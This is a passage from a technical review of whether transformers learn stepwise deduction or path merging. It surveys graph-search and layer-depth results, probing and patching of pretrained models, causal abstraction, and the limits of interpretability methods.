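Saparov and colleagues concluded that standard training may not be enough for transformers to learn search. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) qualifies this by showing that the result depends heavily on the training signal. Its graphs are stars with several arms, and the model has to write out the arm that ends in a given target. During training, the model is given the correct path so far, so it can find every vertex after the first with a single lookup. Only the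 first vertex requires a search, working backward from the target, and a standard model never learns to choose it better than chance.

Hiding some of the correct earlier vertices during training made the task learnable, because the model then trained on shorter versions of the same search. Listing each arm's edges in order also made it learnable, which suggests that part of the difficulty is that each token can attend only to earlier tokens. But in Frydenlund's experiments too, the task became harder with longer or more numerous arms.

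### How far a given number of layers can reach

*Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) gives a theoretical explanation of why a trained model might prefer merging when it has few layers. It studies a task in which the model jumps backward through a sequence of letters, starting from the last one. In each jump, the model finds the previous occurrence of the current letter and moves to the letter right after it. In "baebcabebdea", the first jump leads from the final "a" to a "b", and the second leads to "c". Each jump depends on the result of the one before, as in a chain of single-condition rules.

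"Transformers, Parallel Computation, and Logarithmic Depth" proves that a transformer with one head per layer can make k jumps with ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers, which is five layers for eight jumps. The paper also reports training models with two to six layers on up to 16 jumps. The six-layer model did well on all of them, the five-layer model on up to eight and the four-layer model on up to four, as the formula predicts. The attention patterns resembled the intermediate results in the proof. A five-layer model that makes eight jumps correctly can't be making only one per layer.

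Merging probably can't be much faster than this. Sanford and colleagues show that if a well-known conjecture about parallel computing is true, the number of layers must grow at least in proportion to log k, unless the model becomes very wide. The conjecture is that many computers with limited memory need about log N rounds of communication to tell one ring of N points from two rings of N/2 points.

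Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, add a result about search in graphs with branches, loops and dead ends. Their model writes out a depth-first search. It follows unvisited edges as far as they go, backs up when it gets stuck, and stops when it finds the target. With k layers (k ≥ 3), a transformer can also check before each move whether the target lies within

1 + 2^(k − 3)

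steps. The first layer records the edges, the second collects each vertex's neighbours, each of the next k − 3 layers doubles the radius, and the last layer chooses the move. The table compares this construction with the others.

| Mechanism | Layers for 8 steps | Layers for 16 steps | Layers for 64 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step per layer after the first, as in Brinkmann and colleagues' deduction heads | 9 | 17 | 65 |
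| Sanford and colleagues' jumps | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| Ma and Sojoudi's lookahead | 6 | 7 | 9 |

Ma and Sojoudi's result on exponential reach concerns what a transformer can represent. Their proof about learning covers a two-layer model without the extra lookahead. The first layer is fixed, and training adjusts two heads in the second, one that moves to an unvisited neighbour and one that backs up. They prove that, with suitable initial values and a highly symmetric set of examples, training leads to a model that searches any graph with the same number of vertices. An experiment with 16 vertices matched the predicted learning rates. The learned algorithm makes one move per written token, and the proof doesn't establish whether training would find the doubling layers.

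The order of the premises also affects how long a chain a model can cover. *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) assumes simple rules for how tokens exchange information and shows that a model with L attention layers can cover a chain of between about 2^(L−1) and 3^(L−1) steps. Listing the rules in chain order gives the lower figure, because each token can then merge only with the stretch before it. In a better order, a token can merge with the stretches on both sides at once, which triples its coverage. Shuffling the premises, which this report recommends for other reasons, can therefore change how many rounds a merging model needs.

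### Rules with several conditions

All these results concern rules with a single condition. Deriving one statement from another with such rules is a graph reachability problem, in which each statement is a vertex and each rule is an arrow. "Erin is P8" follows from "Erin is P0" if and only if a path along the arrows leads from P0 to P8. *Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms* (2024) includes reachability among the search tasks that sufficiently wide transformers can solve with a number of layers that grows only logarithmically.

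Path merging works here because joining two rules, such as P0 → P1 and P1 → P2, gives another rule with one condition and one conclusion, P0 → P2. A problem with 30 attributes has at most 30 × 30 = 900 such rules, so a model could store them all.

Rules with several conditions get more complex when combined. "If someone is P and Q then they are R" and "If someone is R and S then they are T" combine into a rule with three conditions, P, Q and S. Further merges add more, and any of the 2³⁰ (more than a billion) subsets of the 30 attributes could be a set of conditions. A model can't precompute all the useful combinations, so it has to determine which conditions hold first.

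The reachable sets that Saparov and colleagues found also fail, for a similar reason. They suggest that in more general reasoning, each fact might store the set of facts provable from it. Suppose Charlie is big and young, and anyone who is both is quiet. "Charlie is quiet" follows from neither fact alone, so it would be in neither set. The model has to combine the two facts before it can apply the rule, and its conclusion may be a condition of the next rule.

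Deduction with definite Horn clauses, which may have any number of conditions, is P-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time. Forward chaining solves it one step at a time, in time proportional to the length n of the problem. A polynomial number of parallel processors probably can't always solve it in a number of rounds that grows like a power of log n. If they could, they could do the same for every problem solvable in polynomial time, which most computer scientists think is impossible, although nobody has proved it. A transformer with few layers and moderate width is this kind of parallel computer, so it probably can't do general deduction in a logarithmic number of layers.

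P-completeness describes how the worst cases scale with problem size, so it doesn't prevent a model with enough layers from solving problems with 30 attributes and a proof depth of 6. Many rules with several conditions are also easier than they look. If each rule in our chain also required Erin to be young, and the problem stated that she was, the first round could remove that condition from every rule and leave an ordinary chain. Problems are harder when a model has to derive several conditions of the same rule, especially if the proof reuses its conclusions so often that it would be enormous as a tree. Parallel methods exist for problems whose proof trees stay small.

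One can test this directly by generating two sets of problems with the same proof depth, one with single-condition rules and one whose rules each need two derived conditions, and measuring how many layers a model needs as the depth increases. A merging model should need about one more layer on the first set each time the depth doubles, but should lose most of this advantage on the second. A stepwise model should need a similar number of layers on both.

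PrOntoQA's basic problems belong to the first kind. ProofWriter has rules with several conditions, but its proofs are at most five steps deep, too shallow to separate the two growth rates clearly. Zhang and colleagues' RP and LP problems, which Vompa and Tammet extended, allow up to three conditions per rule, so the doubling constructions don't apply to them directly.

### What researchers find in pretrained models

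The models described so far learned a single task from scratch. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* also fine-tunes pretrained GPT-2 and Pythia models to track three or five objects through 100 shuffles. Any two neighbouring shuffles combine into one, so the task allows merging as single-condition rules do. The results were close to a doubling pattern. Probe accuracy for the current arrangement rose roughly exponentially from layer to layer, and patching showed that the models stopped depending on exponentially longer stretches of the input. The paper found no evidence of step-by-step tracking.

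Some models combined merging with a shortcut. They first computed whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of the possible arrangements, and then merged shuffles to find the correct one among the rest. These models generally did worse on longer sequences. Which method a model learned depended on its architecture and whether it was pretrained, and sometimes only on the order of the training data. GPT-2 models were split about evenly, while pretrained Pythia models tended to merge without the shortcut. An algorithm found in one model therefore shouldn't be assumed to hold for another, even if both are equally accurate on the same task.

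Results are less uniform for questions that chain several facts. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) tests models on questions that apply up to four relations in turn, such as a person's teacher's employer. Consistent with stepwise chaining, it concludes from probing and activation patching that the models look up the intermediate answers layer by layer, so longer chains need more layers.

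Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, found a different order in two pretrained models, GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B. Their questions required the models to recall and chain up to four real-world facts. To see what a hidden state contained, they inserted it into another prompt and let the model continue the text. On four-step questions that Llama 3 answered correctly, the final answer became readable at the last token at layer 4.2 on average, before the first intermediate answer became readable at the token for the question's subject, at layer 5.6. This reversal did not appear on two-step questions and became more common as the chains got longer.

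A model that derived each answer from the previous one could not do this, but it isn't evidence of path merging either. Liu and colleagues think that the early layers recall many associated facts at once and later layers pick out the relevant ones. A question that ends by asking for a capital city already narrows the answer to a small set, so a plausible guess could appear before the model has identified the country.

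When the facts are in the prompt, many pretrained models don't seem to chain them at all before they start writing. *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2* (2026), a later paper in the same series as the iGSM study, tested models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens. The models had to follow one link in the text and then look up a birth year, which the paper calls arguably the simplest two-step question. With no other text in the prompt, nearly all the models scored within five percentage points of the one-third expected from guessing. Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers did better, at about 50%, and adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of their lead. Vompa and Tammet's tests of larger open models on LP problems suggest the same. If a model can't answer without writing out its steps, it has no internal algorithm to identify, so this is the first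 thing to check.

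## What a recovered tree says about genuine deduction

Suppose a probe recovers the Erin proof from a model's hidden states, and patching confirms that the answer depends on all three needed premises. To conclude that the model deduced that Erin is white, a researcher has to argue roughly as follows:

1. A probe can decode the proof tree from the model's internals.
2. The tree comes from the model's own computation. Neither the probe nor the wording of the problem supplied it.
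3. The model uses what the probe decodes.
4. The model computes the steps in the order of the tree.
5. All this still holds for new proof depths, new names and new premise orders.
6. Therefore, the model deduces the answer in several steps.

### Objections and replies

Experimenters often give the probe part of the tree it is supposed to recover. Zhong and colleagues supplied the statements of the gold proof, and Hou and colleagues gave their height probe only the premises that the proof needs. These probes had to arrange the statements but not select them. Experimenters can avoid this by giving the probe every premise and every derivable conclusion, and counting how often it gets the whole tree right.

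Even a complete tree might not come from the model's reasoning. Hidden states preserve the text, and the text determines the proof, so a trained probe could work out the proof itself. Baselines help, but they rule out only the explanations that somebody has thought of. A probe that had no chance to learn inference, such as Vompa and Tammet's label-free probe, is a stronger answer to this objection.

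A model can also represent a correct proof without using it to produce its answer. Patching tests for this, most convincingly when the researcher has predicted a specific new answer that the patch should produce. The tree may still explain only part of the model's behaviour. Barez and colleagues point out that an analysis can find a real causal pathway and miss others that contribute to the same behaviour.

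The claim about order is the easiest to refute. Vompa and Tammet measured an 8-layer model's confidence in the right answer after each layer. When every rule had one condition, the confidence settled after about log₂(proof depth) layers, or three layers for a proof of depth 6, which suggests that the model merged rules. When every rule had three conditions, it settled only when the number of layers reached the proof depth, which suggests forward chaining. The same model therefore seems to follow the gold order on some problems but not others.

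Shortcuts complicate this reading. On one-condition problems of depth 5, the 4-layer models with vectors of 256 numbers scored 92%, which one step per layer can't explain. But 2-layer models scored 84%, and two rounds of merging cover only four steps, so some of the accuracy probably came from cues in the data. The best reply to the objection about order is to drop the premise that the model follows the dataset's order. A model can deduce an answer without doing so, so the premise matters only for the narrower claim that it followed the gold proof.

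A model can pass a generalisation test without deducing if a cue happens to work on every problem in the test set. A model that does deduce can still fail on deeper proofs, because a network with a fixed number of layers eventually runs out of them. The pattern of failures helps to distinguish a shortage of layers from reliance on a cue. A model that deduces but runs out of layers should solve shallow problems from any generator and fail on deep ones, while a model that relies on a cue should fail wherever the cue is missing, even on shallow problems. Zhang and colleagues' BERT failed on two-step problems from the other generator, as a model relying on a cue would.

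### Three senses of "genuine"

People who ask whether a model "genuinely" deduces may mean that it follows the gold proof, that it follows some valid proof, or that it applies a rule that generalises to new problems. A model can meet some of these criteria but not others, as four imaginary models given the Erin problem show.

| How the model answers | Follows the gold proof | Follows some valid proof | Applies a rule that generalises |
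|---|---|---|---|
| Applies every rule whose conditions hold, layer by layer | Yes, along with other derivations | Yes | Yes, until it runs out of layers |
| Combines rules 3 and 5, then applies the result to Erin | No | Yes | Yes, if it can combine any two such rules |
| Counts the rules, while an unused part of the network derives the proof | No | No | No |
| Reproduces a proof it memorised in training | Yes | Yes | No |

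The network that Zhang and colleagues built by hand works like the model in the top row and also derives "Dave is kind", so a probe for needed premises might do badly on it. The network never selects a proof, but unnecessary steps don't make its derivation invalid. Someone who writes down every consequence of the premises and finds the answer in the list has proved it, if inefficiently. A probe's failure to separate needed premises from distractors is therefore weak evidence against deduction.

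Probing could mislead us about the model that counts rules, because a probe may perfectly decode a proof tree that the model doesn't use. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) use three criteria for when an internal state represents something: it carries the information, the system uses that information, and the state can be wrong. The unused proof meets the first criterion but not the second. The third suggests a test on the model's mistakes. If a model represents "Erin is rough" and uses it, some of its wrong answers should occur when its internal value for that statement is wrong. Ye and colleagues found evidence of this kind in arithmetic models, where most of the unneeded quantities the models computed were ones that a probe had wrongly marked as needed.

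The model that combines rules 3 and 5 never represents "Erin is rough", so the gold tree does not appear. The gold tree is also missing if the problem adds that Erin is red and that red people are white, and the model uses those premises instead. Scoring against every valid proof, including proofs with merged rules such as "if someone is cold then they are white", detects some of these alternative proofs. Even if no known proof appears, the model may have used one that nobody looked for.

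The memorised proof shows why recovering a tree is weak evidence that the model generalises. The model could pass every internal test on the Erin problem and still fail when "cold" is replaced with "zqcold".

### Writing a proof as a program

Causal abstraction is a formal version of the claim that a network implements a particular proof. The Erin proof becomes a small program whose variables are 1 or 0:

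- rough = cold AND rule3
- white = rough AND rule5

Here cold is 1 if the problem states that Erin is cold, and rule3 and rule5 are 1 if it contains those rules. A network implements the program if one can match its internal states to the program's variables so that interventions have the same effects on both. Geiger and colleagues write the condition as

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

L is the network and H is the program. L_i is the network after an intervention i, and ω(i) is the matching intervention on the program. The function τ translates the network's states into values of the program's variables. Intervening on the network and then translating gives the same result as translating and then intervening on the program.

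*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this condition doesn't determine where in the network each variable is. A constructive abstraction does, by assigning each variable a separate group of neurons and leaving the rest unassigned.

A model that merges the rules runs a different program:

- merged = rule3 AND rule5
- white = cold AND merged

The two programs give the same answer for all eight combinations of premises, so we can't distinguish them by deleting premises from the text, but we can by swapping an inner variable between problems. In one problem, Erin is cold and rule 3 is present, but rule 5 is missing. In another, both rules are present, but Erin isn't cold. The answer to both is "false". Copying `rough` from the first problem into the second gives 1 AND 1, so the stepwise program now answers "true". Copying `merged` gives 0 AND 0, so the merging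 program still answers "false".

Researchers measure the match by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of such swaps after which the network gives the program's answer. The eight combinations form 64 pairs of problems, and swapping the value of rough changes the stepwise program's answer in only 12 of them. A swap that had no effect on the network would therefore score 52 out of 64, so the baseline is 81%.

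Variables rarely correspond to particular neurons. Geiger and colleagues describe a network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, such as both pairs matching. No grouping of its neurons fitted the obvious program for this task, but a grouping of coordinates did after the layer's vectors were rotated. Researchers therefore apply a reversible function, the alignment map, to the hidden state, swap some of the resulting coordinates, and convert back. Distributed alignment search trains this map so that the network's answers after a swap match the program's.

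### The non-linear representation dilemma

The definition becomes too permissive if the alignment map can be any reversible function. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network that solves it, under these assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- No two inputs produce the same hidden state at any layer.
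- At every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in a suitable order.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the theorem holds because the map can do the reasoning, which is also the problem with a probe that deduces the tree itself. A hidden state identifies the whole text, so the map can compute from it whether Erin is rough and write the result into the coordinates reserved for that variable. After a swap, the reverse map only has to produce a hidden state that makes the network give the required answer, and the assumptions guarantee that one exists. So under this definition, any network that answers the Erin problems correctly implements both the stepwise and the merging program.

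Sutter and colleagues also tested whether such maps can be learned in practice. They gave Pythia language models a task that involved working out, for instance, that if Juana and Kristi found a mango and Kristi gave it away, Juana received it. The algorithm had one inner variable, representing which person was the giver. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task, but non-linear maps also aligned the algorithm with smaller models, and perfectly with randomly initialised models of every size. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at about training step 3,000, but a flexible enough map scored nearly 100% throughout training. Linear maps reached that level only in the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed the model's accuracy on the task.

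A linear map may miss a proof that the model stores non-linearly, while a flexible one can find a proof in a network that can't do the task. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose between them. They suggest using linear maps when there is reason to believe the model encodes the relevant information linearly, and otherwise trading off a map's complexity against its accuracy.

### Limiting the map and testing it on new cases

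Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem. They compare it with older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that claims about which computation a physical system performs become trivial if the standards are loose enough. In their view, the theorem's elaborate maps count as implementations because they give real control over the network, but such an implementation may explain very little. A good explanation should also predict what the network will do with untried inputs. For example, if a child compares shapes and faces by a general procedure, the same procedure should work for arrows.

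In the Erin problem, this means learning the map on some names and attributes and testing it on others without retraining. When Sutter and colleagues tested a map on names that weren't in its training data, it failed. Their maps did work on new examples of the kind they were trained on, so the test has to change more than the individual sentences.

Geiger and colleagues also see some justification for linear maps, because later parts of a network can easily read information that is stored linearly. They knew of no pretrained language model that had been shown to store a causal variable non-linearly. But linearity is not enough protection, because *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) showed that a linear map can join two unrelated directions, one that separates the inputs and one that changes the output.

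One thought experiment adds a neuron to a language model that records whether a sentence's subject is male or female but has no effect on the rest of the model. The model also has a direction that determines whether the next verb is singular or plural. A map that combines the two makes it look as if the subject's gender controls the verb, so that "the woman" takes "are". This differs from the patching illusion with an inactive pathway, because the model normally uses the direction that controls the verb. Distributed alignment search found such parasite features in two tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, when it used linear maps slightly more flexible than rotations.

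For proofs, the problem case is a model that merges rules 3 and 5 but also contains a readable direction for "Erin is rough" that it doesn't use. A linear map could combine that direction with one that pushes the answer towards "true", and the model would then appear to run the stepwise program. Editing the text wouldn't reveal the mistake, because both programs need the same premises. Testing with new names might not reveal it either, if both directions work for every name. Copying the whole hidden state at the relevant token should reveal it, because that also copies the answer direction's value from the source problem, where the answer was "false".

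### Several explanations for one behaviour

More than one explanation may meet the same strict standard. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to search all its circuits, the subnetworks that might produce the behaviour. They found 85 circuits that reproduced it perfectly, and each could be consistently interpreted as a combination of logic gates in an average of 536 ways. When they instead started from two candidate algorithms and tried to match them to the network, they found 159 perfect alignments, including some for each algorithm.

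In networks trained on various logic gates, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five. Training one network on several gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found a similar result in GPT-2, using the same kind of sentence about giving as Sutter and colleagues. They trained a search to select connections between the model's components, then penalised it for selecting the same ones again. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and each was 100% accurate with all other connections switched off. The circuits shared 96 connections, or 4.1% of all the distinct connections in the two. Chen and colleagues call this close to chance, although two random selections of these sizes would share about 46.

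The intact model may not use both circuits. When Chen and colleagues removed the first circuit and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46.2%, even though the remaining connections included over 90% of the second circuit. Either the few shared connections matter a great deal, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the model is removed. A search over roughly 32,500 connections may also assemble a working circuit that the model never runs as a unit. Chen and colleagues conclude that circuits are meaningful, but that each is one of many valid realisations and not *the* mechanism.

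The circuit found for a task can also depend on the examples used to find it. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared variants of the same task, and in only 43 of 136 pairs did each variant's circuit also explain the other. The paper takes this as evidence that one task can involve several mechanisms. By contrast, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of whole components are not specific to their task, since removing one damages an unrelated task about as much as its own. Similarly, removing Nguyen and colleagues' deduction heads also hurt general knowledge.

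One reply is that different circuits can implement the same proof. For example, a model might compute "Erin is rough" at two tokens with a different circuit at each, and both circuits would implement the same program. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) treats two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other, and estimates this by comparing the hidden states of many networks.

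One test used six algorithms that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once, with 100 networks generated for each algorithm. Four of the algorithms sort the list and two count. On a scale where 1 means that two groups of networks can't be told apart by their hidden states, pairs of sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, while pairs of one sorting and one counting algorithm averaged 0.01. One could similarly build one family of networks that chains rules and another that merges them, then check which family a trained model resembles.

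Méloux and colleagues also consider the pragmatic reply that several explanations are acceptable as long as each one predicts and helps control the model's behaviour. This works less well when the explanations make different predictions, as the stepwise and merging programs do for longer chains and for rules with several conditions. A researcher who wants to know where the model will fail then has to choose between them. One guide is stability, since *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites evidence that models which use the same circuitry across variants of a task generalise better to longer and recombined inputs. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) suggests asking whether different methods converge on equivalent representations, without assuming that any of them has found the true one.

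### Formal limits

*SIFT* (2026) proves that a test based on a fixed set of interventions can't distinguish two mechanisms that respond identically to all of them, since identical data lead to identical scores. This applies directly to the two Erin programs, which premise deletion can't separate however many problems the researcher tests. A researcher who claims that a model follows a particular proof should therefore name the rival proofs that the interventions could have ruled out.

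*Intrinsic Structure* (2026) looks for something that the data do determine uniquely. It describes how hidden states change from layer to layer by a spectrum, a set of numbers that doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates. The error in estimating the spectrum from M samples shrinks in proportion to 1/√M. But another theorem shows that, in the conditions measured in real models, this uniquely determined object can't also be the one that people can read. The results rest on an assumption that real models satisfy only approximately. They don't rule out legible proof trees, but the uniqueness of the spectrum can't be used to argue that a tree is unique.

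Other methods add a further step by reading features from a simpler network trained to imitate part of the model. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested such networks for five model families. They compared the 20 most active features before and after replacing one word with a synonym. In the worst layer, the overlap (shared features divided by all features in either set) was between 0.27 and 0.70, depending on the model and the type of simpler network. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, the overlap was between 0.05 and 0.38.

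Some of this instability comes from the models themselves, since GPT-2 changed its predicted next word for 21% of the single-word replacements. Ladner and Althoff also computed guaranteed upper bounds on how far a stand-in can depart from the model when words are replaced by synonyms. Retraining a GPT-2 stand-in to lower this bound cut it by about 90%, but only two or three of the 20 features were guaranteed to stay among the most active. A proof read from a stand-in therefore relies on the extra assumption that the stand-in computes what the model computes on that problem. A simple check for any recovered tree is to reword the problem, for example by replacing "cold" with "chilly" throughout the Erin problem, and see whether the method returns the same tree.
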